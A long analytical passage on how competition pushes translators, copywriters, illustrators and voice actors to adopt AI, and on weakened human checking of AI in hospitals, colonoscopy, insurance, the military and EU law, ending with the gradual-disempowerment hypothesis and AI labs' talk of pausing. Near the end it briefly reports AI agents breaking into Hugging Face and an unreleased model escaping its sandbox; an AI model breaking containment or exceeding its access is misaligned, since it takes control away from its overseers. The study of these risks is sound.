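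The Guild's next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and 90% of the members who voted approved it, according to WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). It keeps all the 2023 rules on AI and adds that a company must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' scripts, or films and programmes based on them, to train a commercial AI system. The WGA summary says the union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The rule does not entitle writers to payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI. The union had concentrated on its health fund, which was under strain from rising medical costs and a shrinking industry.

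These rules protect a writer who has been hired, but they don't oblige a studio to hire anyone. If a studio consents to AI and one writer uses it to deliver a script in half the time, competing writers may feel they have to do the same, even though nobody can order them to. The union asks members to contact it if a company asks them to use AI, but it gives no figures on how often this happens.

### Selling human work

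People without a union contract can avoid using AI if enough buyers pay extra for human work, as some illustrators' clients do, or if the profession punishes those who use it. Both depend on buyers or colleagues being able to tell who has used AI.

Suppose again that clients pay €0.10 a word for human translation and €0.04 for post-editing, so that a translator earns €50 an hour without AI and €40 by post-editing, which is twice as fast. Suppose also that some post-editors pass off their work as human, and that clients who can't tell the difference pay only €0.07 a word for anything sold as human. The honest translator's earnings fall to €35 an hour, while the cheats earn €70. She would earn more by post-editing openly for €40. A certificate that clients trusted would restore her €50, so it would be worth having if it cost less than €10 an hour.

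Existing certificates don't quite do this job. Nearly 92% of the Quebec respondents were certified translators, but certification shows that they are qualified, not that they work without AI. Since 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association separate from the screenwriters' union, has offered a "Human Authored" mark for books. The mark relies on authors' own declarations that they wrote the text themselves, which a dishonest author could also make. The drawing bets in the Chinese art community show how hard it can be to settle a dispute about a finished piece.

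### What the law lets freelancers agree on

Employees can legally join a union and bargain over their pay. But competition law generally treats freelancers as separate businesses, so if they agree on a minimum price, they may be committing illegal price fixing.

In the 1990s the FTC, a federal competition authority, took action against the International Association of Conference Interpreters, which had about 2,500 members worldwide but only about 140 in the United States. It ruled that the association's minimum daily rates were illegal, whatever benefits they might have had. A judge had also found that the association could not use the legal exemption for unions because it had chosen to be a professional association instead. The order covered both translation and interpreting. If anyone raised the subject of American fees at a members' meeting, the association had to warn them, then send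 them out, and finally adjourn the meeting if the discussion continued. The association could still publish accurate historical data on the market, according to NAJIT's *Growing Pains*.

An agreement to refuse AI might be easier to defend than an agreement on prices. The interpreters also had rules that did not concern money, including one that in most cases prohibited using portable equipment instead of a soundproof booth. The FTC dismissed its case against these rules because it had almost no evidence that they harmed competition, and not enough to show that the association had market power. The dismissal is a fairly close precedent for a professional ban on a cheaper technology. But if an association that included most of a country's translators banned post-editing, prices could easily rise, and the FTC might then find the evidence it had lacked. *The American Association of Language Specialists*,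 an earlier FTC settlement, required another interpreters' association to give up agreements that limited its members' working time or conditions.

In January 2025, the FTC announced a policy that was more favourable to freelancers, stating that the antitrust exemption for workers who organise or bargain over their pay does not depend on whether a company classifies them as independent contractors (FTC, 2025). The policy describes how the authority intends to enforce the law, but it does not bind the courts, which have ruled inconsistently on contractors. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, and MLex reported that they called the policy statement "senseless" (*US FTC Republicans say statement on labor antitrust exemption 'senseless'*). Ferguson became the authority's chairman later that month, so a translators' association would take a risk by relying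 on the policy.

The European Union has gone further. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) apply to self-employed people who rely mainly on their own labour. Those whose position is comparable to that of employees can negotiate collectively without breaking the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. The Commission also says it will not act against collective agreements by other self-employed people in this group who have much less bargaining power than their clients. A group of translators might therefore be able to negotiate post-editing rates with a large agency.

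But the guidelines don't cover agreements that freelancers make only among themselves. In one of the European Commission's examples, delivery riders negotiate their fees with the platforms, which the guidelines allow, but also agree with one another to make no more than twenty deliveries in four hours. The guidelines don't protect the delivery limit, so the authorities would have to judge it on its own merits. The same would apply to a pact among translators to turn down all post-editing, unless it was part of preparing for negotiations with agencies. The guidelines also exclude agreements on what freelancers charge consumers, so they wouldn't protect illustrators who agreed on prices for private commissions.

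### Are the four professions locked in?

A profession is in competitive lock-in if most members would prefer to stop using AI, nobody can afford to stop alone, and stopping together would be illegal or would fail. None of the four professions has tried to give up AI collectively after adopting it widely, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on how each market works.

| | Would most prefer to stop? | Is it too costly to stop alone? | Would stopping together be blocked or fail? |
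|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | Unclear: many dislike post-editing, but feelings about AI are mixed | For some who depend on agencies | Probably, except where mistakes are expensive |
| Copywriters | Perhaps: 64% would erase AI | Unknown | Probably, because clients have chatbots too |
| Illustrators | Many have never started | Not for those whose buyers want human work | Partly: shared norms limit its use but don't prevent displacement |
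| Voice actors | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: contracts control replicas of an actor but not every synthetic voice |

No profession clearly meets all three conditions. Translators who get most of their work from large agencies come closest, but they are only part of their profession. Many other translators were still refusing post-editing in 2022 and 2024, and there is little recent evidence on how they have fared since. Translators also don't seem to be looking mainly for a collective solution. When Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators how they were sustaining their careers, the most common answers were specialisation and further training. Working with other translators was a less common answer.

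Illustrators are the best evidence that a profession can avoid adopting AI, at least while many of its buyers object to it. However, illustrators' norms and voice actors' contracts don't stop clients from replacing them.

Copywriters are the hardest to judge. Most of them would erase AI, but that would also take it away from their clients and rivals. If only copywriters agreed to stop using it, a client who found their fees too high could still ask a chatbot for the text. A copywriter who would gladly erase AI might therefore refuse to join such an agreement. ProCopywriters reports rising day rates, but its published results don't compare the incomes of copywriters who use AI and those who refuse to, so they don't show what stopping alone would cost.

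## Does the same pressure weaken human checking where errors do more harm?

If a copywriter has to work too fast and produces a dull web page, the client can ask her to rewrite it. But a patient who gets a bad translation of her discharge instructions may take the wrong dose before anyone notices. Hospitals, courts and armies use AI too, and they often rely on a person to catch its mistakes.

That person needs information, time, skill and authority to have meaningful control. A translator who checks a hospital leaflet needs the original text and enough time to compare every sentence with it. She also has to know both languages and some medicine, and be able to stop the hospital from printing a bad translation. Even if she lacks any of these, the hospital can still truthfully say that a human checked the leaflet.

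### Post-editing as human oversight

Post-editing is one of the older examples of people overseeing AI. Suppose a hospital leaflet has 1,200 words, a careful check of the machine's draft takes two hours, and the translator needs to earn €40 an hour. (The figures are invented.)

| Rate per word | Fee for the leaflet | Time she can spend at €40 an hour | Hourly pay if she takes two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
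| €0.10 | €120 | 3 hours | €60 |
| €0.05 | €60 | 1 hour 30 minutes | €30 |
| €0.03 | €36 | 54 minutes | €18 |

Once the rate falls to €0.05, she must rush or earn less than she needs. Nobody has told her to check less carefully, and her contract may still require her to correct every mistake.

Skill is likely to suffer next if, as the Financial Times reported, less experienced people replace the translators who refuse this work.

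A rushed check can also make checking look like a waste of money. Suppose the draft contains five mistakes, each of which would cost the hospital €30 on average. A careful check costs €80 and catches four, which prevents €120 in losses. A rushed check of 54 minutes costs €36 and catches only one, which prevents €30. A hospital that has only bought rushed checks would save money by dropping them, and might never find out that a careful check was worth buying.

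The hospital should sometimes drop the check. If the draft contained only a single €30 mistake, even a perfect check would cost more than it saved. So companies may stop paying for human review because the machines have improved, rather than because of competitive pressure. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to count the mistakes that post-editors miss at different rates of pay, and none of the surveys of translators did this.

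### Translation in hospitals and courts

Federal law bars American hospitals from dropping the human check on their most important machine translations. Under a rule that took effect in July 2024, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, says the regulations cover virtually every organisation in the health care system.

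The rule was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. A court had struck down parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but only those on gender identity. The health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, though its notice didn't mention translation.

According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, HHS justified the rule partly by saying that all the studies it had reviewed found unacceptably high error rates in machine translation. HHS proposed the rule in 2022, so those studies predate ChatGPT.

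In a 2019 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Elaine Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate on 100 sets of discharge instructions from an emergency department. The program translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained mistakes that could have caused significant harm. A typical set had six or seven sentences, so there would be roughly one such sentence for every two Chinese-speaking patients. The researchers judged the potential for harm and did not follow patients to see whether anyone was hurt. Current programs would probably do much better, though perhaps not in every language.

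It is hard to say how many hospitals follow the rule. Dynamic Language, a translation company, says most organisations can't tell from their records which translations a human reviewed. The company sells a service that would fix this, and it gives no figures to support the claim.

A hospital could also obey the rule with little checking, because the rule requires a qualified reviewer but sets no minimum time or rate of pay. The 54-minute check would satisfy it. Spoken conversation is even harder to check. If an AI interpreter mistranslates a doctor's words into Vietnamese as she speaks, the patient hears the mistake before anyone can review it. According to a comment on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, the rules on interpreters neither clearly include nor exclude AI.

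Courts can sometimes correct a bad translation afterwards. In 2018, a federal judge in Kansas threw out drug evidence because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The program's Spanish was closer to asking whether the trooper could find the car, and the judge decided that the driver had not validly consented. But this driver had a lawyer with every reason to look for a mistake, while a patient who misunderstands a leaflet usually has nobody to look for one.

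### Do doctors lose the skill to check AI?

Medical researchers have tried to measure whether people get worse at a job after AI has helped them with it. Most of the evidence is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks suspicious spots on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

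AI seems to help doctors find adenomas during colonoscopies while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. However, doctors can only correct the AI if they can spot what it misses.

Budzyń and colleagues tested this at four Polish centres in a 2025 *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* study, which Zhou reviews. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

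The drop of six percentage points is probably not just chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% before to 55% after, but doctors in this study found adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the later detection rate.

Zhou has more serious doubts. The centres were meant to assign AI by the date of the examination, but it isn't clear that the date decided this for every patient in the later group, who were examined without it. The study also doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can make a large difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these adenomas matter most.

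The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was steeper in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This counts slightly against the study, because we would expect the same pattern if part of the fall was due to chance. A centre that has just had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this Polish study. A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, provides contrary evidence. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

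| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients and doctors.

This is a better design than the Polish one, but the results are inconclusive. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so the trial would not have shown whether AI had made doctors worse at noticing them.

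AI might also change what doctors pay attention to. A letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reinterprets a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. Over three years, the doctors got better at finding adenomas even when they weren't using AI. But they found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the AI's markings draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If that is right, doctors could keep their skills and score well on the standard measure but still become worse at checking the AI.

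None of this shows that competition forced the doctors to use AI. They seem freer to reject it than post-editors are. Zhou's own hospital in California tried a similar system for three months, found no clear benefit and decided not to continue. The American Gastroenterological Association has made no recommendation either way. A hospital can drop a tool like this without losing patients to a rival, since few patients would know whether either hospital used it. Individual doctors may have less choice. In Poland, the examination date was supposed to determine whether they used AI, and the detection studies don't report whether they had wanted it.

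### When the buyer is a government

The US Department of Defense put much more direct pressure on a company that wanted to limit how the military used its AI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for the department had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding that it should.

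In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a company from defence work because it could be a route for spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk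 under two laws.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered Hegseth's decision reasonable and accepted his argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted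 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request.

Other suppliers accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) reports that on 1 May the department announced agreements to use AI from eight companies on those networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The department said the companies had agreed to "any lawful use", according to the Miami Herald. The case file in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity.

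Competition among suppliers helped the department, much as other translators' willingness to post-edit helps an agency. Claude was at first the only AI model available on classified networks. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the experience had taught the department not to rely on one partner, so it signed up several to ensure "diversity of supply".

But the pressure came from a buyer with the power of the state. A translation agency can stop sending a translator work, but it can't forbid its other suppliers to deal with her or threaten to use the law to make her work on its terms. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and Lin noted that the department was free to choose one. If the department had simply switched vendors, this would be a much better example of competition weakening a limit on AI.

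Anthropic could also afford to refuse, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency was said to be using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the ban. A supplier whose product the buyer badly wants is in a stronger position than a freelance translator an agency can quickly replace.

People who care about human control could take either side in this dispute. Anthropic wanted a human to decide before its model was used to kill. The department's supporters can reply that elected officials should control the military, and that a private company with a veto would weaken that control. Anthropic itself said military decisions belonged to the department.

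The restrictions also gave Anthropic very little meaningful control, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see directly how the department used Claude, and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Under the agreements with the eight companies, the department can use their models for whatever the law permits, and the companies have not reserved the right to object. The agreements don't show that any of these models now operates a weapon without supervision.

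### Do laws protect the check better than contracts do?

Liability can keep a check in place by making mistakes more expensive. In the leaflet example, a mistake cost the hospital €30. If patients could sue and the average cost rose to €100, the rushed check would save €100 for €36, so the hospital would no longer drop it. The careful check would save €400 for €80, which is better still. But someone first has to discover the mistake and trace it to the hospital. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma may not develop cancer for years, and even then may be unable to prove that a more attentive doctor would have found it.

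Licensing protects the skill of the people who do the checking. If a hospital's doctors refuse to work with an AI system, the hospital can't replace them with people who have never been to medical school, whereas an agency can send a post-editing job to almost anyone. But licensed checkers may still have too little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had picked out the claims because the treatment didn't match a list of those the company accepted for the diagnosis.

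Cigna replied that the process covered common, low-cost procedures and that patients had already been treated, so nobody went without care. The software was also far simpler than today's AI. But the reviewers were qualified doctors with formal authority to overrule the software, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring meaningful control by law. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

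These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems such as those for credit scoring and screening job applicants, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. The Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

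The official reason for the delay was to give the EU time to finish the technical standards companies would follow. European politicians also defended it as a way to protect competitiveness, so it is at least weak evidence that competition loosened a rule on human control. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the change was too timid, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only postponed the problem.

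Even when they apply, the duties will leave out much of the work described here. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have affected a dispute like Anthropic's. Its preamble also gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that need not count as high-risk. Article 14 may therefore not apply when a court clerk puts a witness's letter through a translation program, even if the judge relies on the result.

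| | Information | Time | Skill | Authority to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical post-editing job | Original text and draft | Shrinks with the rate | Up to the agency | Can rewrite any sentence |
| US health translation rule | Not specified | Not specified | Qualified translator required | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Not specified | Required | Required |

Neither law says how long a check should take. "Support" in Article 26 might include enough time, but a regulator or court would have to decide that. A legal minimum would be difficult to set, since a simple appointment letter needs far less checking than a consent form for surgery.

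The American screenwriters' contract suggests another approach, which is to protect the fee and let the writer decide how long to spend. If hospitals had to pay the full translation rate for critical texts, even when a machine wrote the draft, the fee would cover three hours of work on the leaflet. But the hospital would lose most of what it saves by using a machine, and might respond by translating fewer leaflets.

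## What can these professions tell us about human control of AI?

A hospital that pays only for rushed checks has less control over its leaflets, but it could go back to careful checks next year. Some researchers worry that if many institutions make decisions like this at once, people could become unable to reverse them. Under their hypothesis, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in institutions, without a sudden takeover.

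### From losing work to losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Voters and shoppers also steer governments and companies on purpose, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and it also needs soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue can give their citizens less attention. Culture depends on people too, since a custom that ruins the communities following it tends to disappear with them.

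The next claim is that competition rewards replacing people with AI. A company that has a person review every decision would be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a country that relied on human officers and officials could fall behind other countries. People can lose influence even if nobody wants them to, because managers and officials who refuse to replace them lose customers or power to those who do.

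Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another until they were effectively irreversible, and could even end in human extinction. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could try to make up for this by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue, and the companies could spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax. People might be quite rich for much of this process, but they would have less and less say in what happened.

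Parts of the argument are older. Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition can make technological change seem unstoppable, even though each person or country is free to hold out for a while. In 2019 Paul Christiano suggested that machine learning would make society better at pursuing whatever it can measure, at the expense of things it can't. In 2021 Andrew Critch imagined a "production web", in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until none of them has a commercial reason to protect people's wellbeing.

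*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the economic part as a chain of events: capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, they can't afford the basics, and they lose their autonomy. Chin thinks the chain would be hard to break at the start because people mostly want capable AI, so the protections would have to come later.

Chin's precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices. Automated trading had taken years to spread through the market, but the crash and recovery took less than half an hour. The episode is a good example of slow adoption ending in sudden failure, but a poor example of people permanently losing control, since prices recovered and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their autonomy.

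### Do people fight back?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this one count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who see what is happening and organise against it. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to cause similar conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who lose by it, possibly long before AI can do everyone's job. He also expects countries with different laws and welfare systems to take different paths, which would make a single worldwide slide less likely.

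The creative professions give him some support. American screenwriters went on strike and won the right to refuse AI, and illustrators shun colleagues who use it. Some freelancers in the European Union can also bargain collectively in ways that would be legally risky in the United States. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force once employers can use AI instead. But the video game actors foresaw this and won the right to suspend consent to their digital replicas during a strike.

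However, these victories don't stop clients from using a machine instead of hiring anyone. Almost all established illustrators on Pixiv declined to switch to AI, but newcomers filled the site with AI images. Netflix recast German actors who refused its training clause. Jedlička's history is better evidence that people will revolt than that they will win, since he concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread and that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

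He also overstates what the disempowerment argument leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues discuss boycotts, strikes, taxes and laws requiring human oversight, and they think people can still intervene. But they argue that such measures will probably not last, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it. So the disagreement is about whether resistance can last as AI improves.

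These professions can't yet settle the question of human control. The screenwriters have kept their AI rules in a contract that runs until 2030, but they won those rules while studios still needed writers, and they would have less leverage in a strike if studios needed them less. The professions also can't easily disprove the claim that people who resist AI will "eventually" be displaced. The British translators least willing to post-edit were no less likely than others to expect to stay in the profession, and Danish employees who didn't use chatbots earned as much as those who did, but someone who believes the claim can reply that it is too early to tell.

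### Where the comparison fails

Mistakes in most creative work do little damage, so clients have little reason to pay for care. Where mistakes do serious damage, competition can reward care instead. Some clients will still pay a good translator's full rate to avoid them, and a company known for dangerous mistakes may lose its customers to a more careful rival. This protection fails if nobody can tell who made the mistake, or if it harms someone other than the customer. Even so, we can't assume that aircraft inspections will face the same price pressure as web copy.

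Freelancers are also easier to replace than judges or surgeons. Thousands of them compete for agency work, most have little bargaining power, and a client can replace any one of them within hours. Many judges and surgeons work in institutions that face less competition. Criminal courts, for example, don't lose defendants to faster courts. Armies do have rivals, and in wartime they could face far greater pressure than copywriters do. In either case, we would learn more from studying courts and armies directly.

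The largest gap in this evidence is that it shows people losing income, which is different from losing control. A translator who loses an agency's work is poorer, but she still has her vote, and she never controlled the agency. The clients who decided to replace her are people too. If they wanted cheaper translations and got them, buyers were still getting what they wanted from the economy, even though she was not. Disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense requires buyers to lose their influence as well, and nothing that has happened to translators or illustrators shows this.

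The loss of a few professions would also barely affect workers' share of national income. Suppose everyone in a profession that earned 0.1% of national income lost those earnings and never found other work, while total income stayed the same. A labour share of 60% would fall to 59.9%, and it would take 300 such professions to bring it down to 30%. The hypothesis is about AI that can do nearly all work, and we can't learn from these professions whether such AI will arrive or what people would do about it.

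### What carries over

The pressure on checking seems likely to carry over, because it isn't specific to translation. It can arise wherever someone pays for checks and can't easily see whether they are careful. Even licensed doctors lacked meaningful control when they spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim. Kulveit and colleagues predict that government oversight boards will similarly keep their formal powers but be unable to follow what the AI systems beneath them are doing. As with post-editing, control could be lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

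What these professions show about refusal also applies, at least in part, to human control of AI. A refusal restrains a buyer only if the buyer can't find someone else. Agencies could usually find another post-editor, and the US defence department found eight companies to supply AI without Anthropic's restrictions. A film star's familiar German dubbing voice is harder to replace. So in any field where people check AI, their authority to reject its output is weak, whatever their contracts say, if a less qualified person could quickly replace them when they refuse to approve work they think unsafe.

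A third effect is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over, even before it can. This would make the prediction partly self-fulfilling, since fewer people would be able to do the work or check it. Some Quebec translators were reluctant to supervise students, which is consistent with the prediction, but the sample was tiny and their reasons are unknown.

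### How far should the evidence move anyone?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that competition will eventually cause people to lose control of their main institutions. She then learns that competition forced many people in the creative professions to adopt AI. (The existing evidence is weaker than this, and the numbers here are invented.) How much more worried should she be?

Compelled adoption of AI in these professions is only weak evidence that people will lose control of it, because such adoption would not be very surprising even if control were safe. Clients have long used cheaper methods to put pressure on freelancers, in societies that kept control of their governments and armies. If a reader expects compelled adoption in 90% of the futures in which people lose control of AI and in 80% of those in which they keep it, seeing it should only slightly raise their estimate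 of the risk.

| Out of 1,000 possible futures | People lose control | People keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Creative workers compelled to adopt AI | 180 | 640 |
| Creative workers not compelled | 20 | 160 |

Creative workers are compelled to adopt AI in 820 of these futures, and people lose control in 180 of those. Her estimate of the chance of losing control should therefore rise from 20% to only about 22%. If she had learned instead that creative workers were not compelled, her estimate should have fallen to 11%, because people lose control in 20 of the other 180 futures. On these numbers, compelled adoption among copywriters is much weaker evidence about control than its absence would be.

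The four professions are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they encountered the same technology at around the same time and some of them share clients. If she counted them as four independent pieces of evidence of this strength, her estimate would rise too far, from 20% to 29%.

Someone who finds the professions more alarming probably disagrees with the 80% figure. If she thinks compelled adoption would occur in only 45% of the futures in which people keep control, the news should raise her belief to 33%. To defend the 45% figure, she would have to explain why a society able to control AI in its hospitals and armies would usually protect freelance copywriters as well. Perhaps both depend on the same ability to organise. But voters might care a great deal about hospitals and hardly at all about copywriters.

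News that was four times as likely if people were going to lose control of AI as if they were going to keep it would raise her belief that they will lose it from 20% to 50%. For example, a 20% belief means that people lose control in 200 of 1,000 possible futures and keep it in 800. If the news occurs in 40% of the 200 and 10% of the 800, it occurs in 80 futures of each kind, so the two outcomes are equally likely once she hears it.

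Such news might come from hospitals. Several competing hospital groups might drop a check on their AI because their rivals had. Patients would die, investigators would trace the deaths to the missing check, and most people would want it back, but ten years later no regulator, insurer or court would have managed to restore it. The failure to restore the check matters most, because societies that keep control still make bad decisions under pressure but usually correct the ones that kill people. The European Union's postponement of its oversight rules is much weaker evidence, since the rules had never applied and now have a new starting date.

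### Restraint that depends on rivals

AI developers are a more direct test, because they decide how capable the technology becomes. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not call for a slowdown itself.

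Like the copywriters who use AI but would erase it, the signatories carry on with something they would like everyone to be able to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that blames its rivals for its haste is also excusing itself. These employees, like the translators, are reporting what they believe would happen if they held back.

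OpenAI has paused training on its own at least once. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had to pause training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) dates a pause to September and quotes OpenAI as saying that it came "at a real competitive cost". These may be separate pauses or different accounts of the same one. Either way, a leading developer stopped some of its most important work without waiting for its rivals, so it can't be strictly true that no developer can do so. However, a company can bear a pause after an accident much more easily than a permanent limit.

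In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Anthropic as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

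Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not be left behind.

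Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. Until OpenAI fills these gaps, nobody can tell how much it is offering to give up, because a limit far above its present models wouldn't restrict it for years.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Pachocki had already published OpenAI's record on this measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as acknowledging that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

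Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the equivalent record for Anthropic and offered to work on shared measures. One company had disclosed something useful to its rivals, and a rival soon did the same. Conditional restraint is supposed to work this way, although a company gives up far less by sharing a chart than by surrendering a year's lead.

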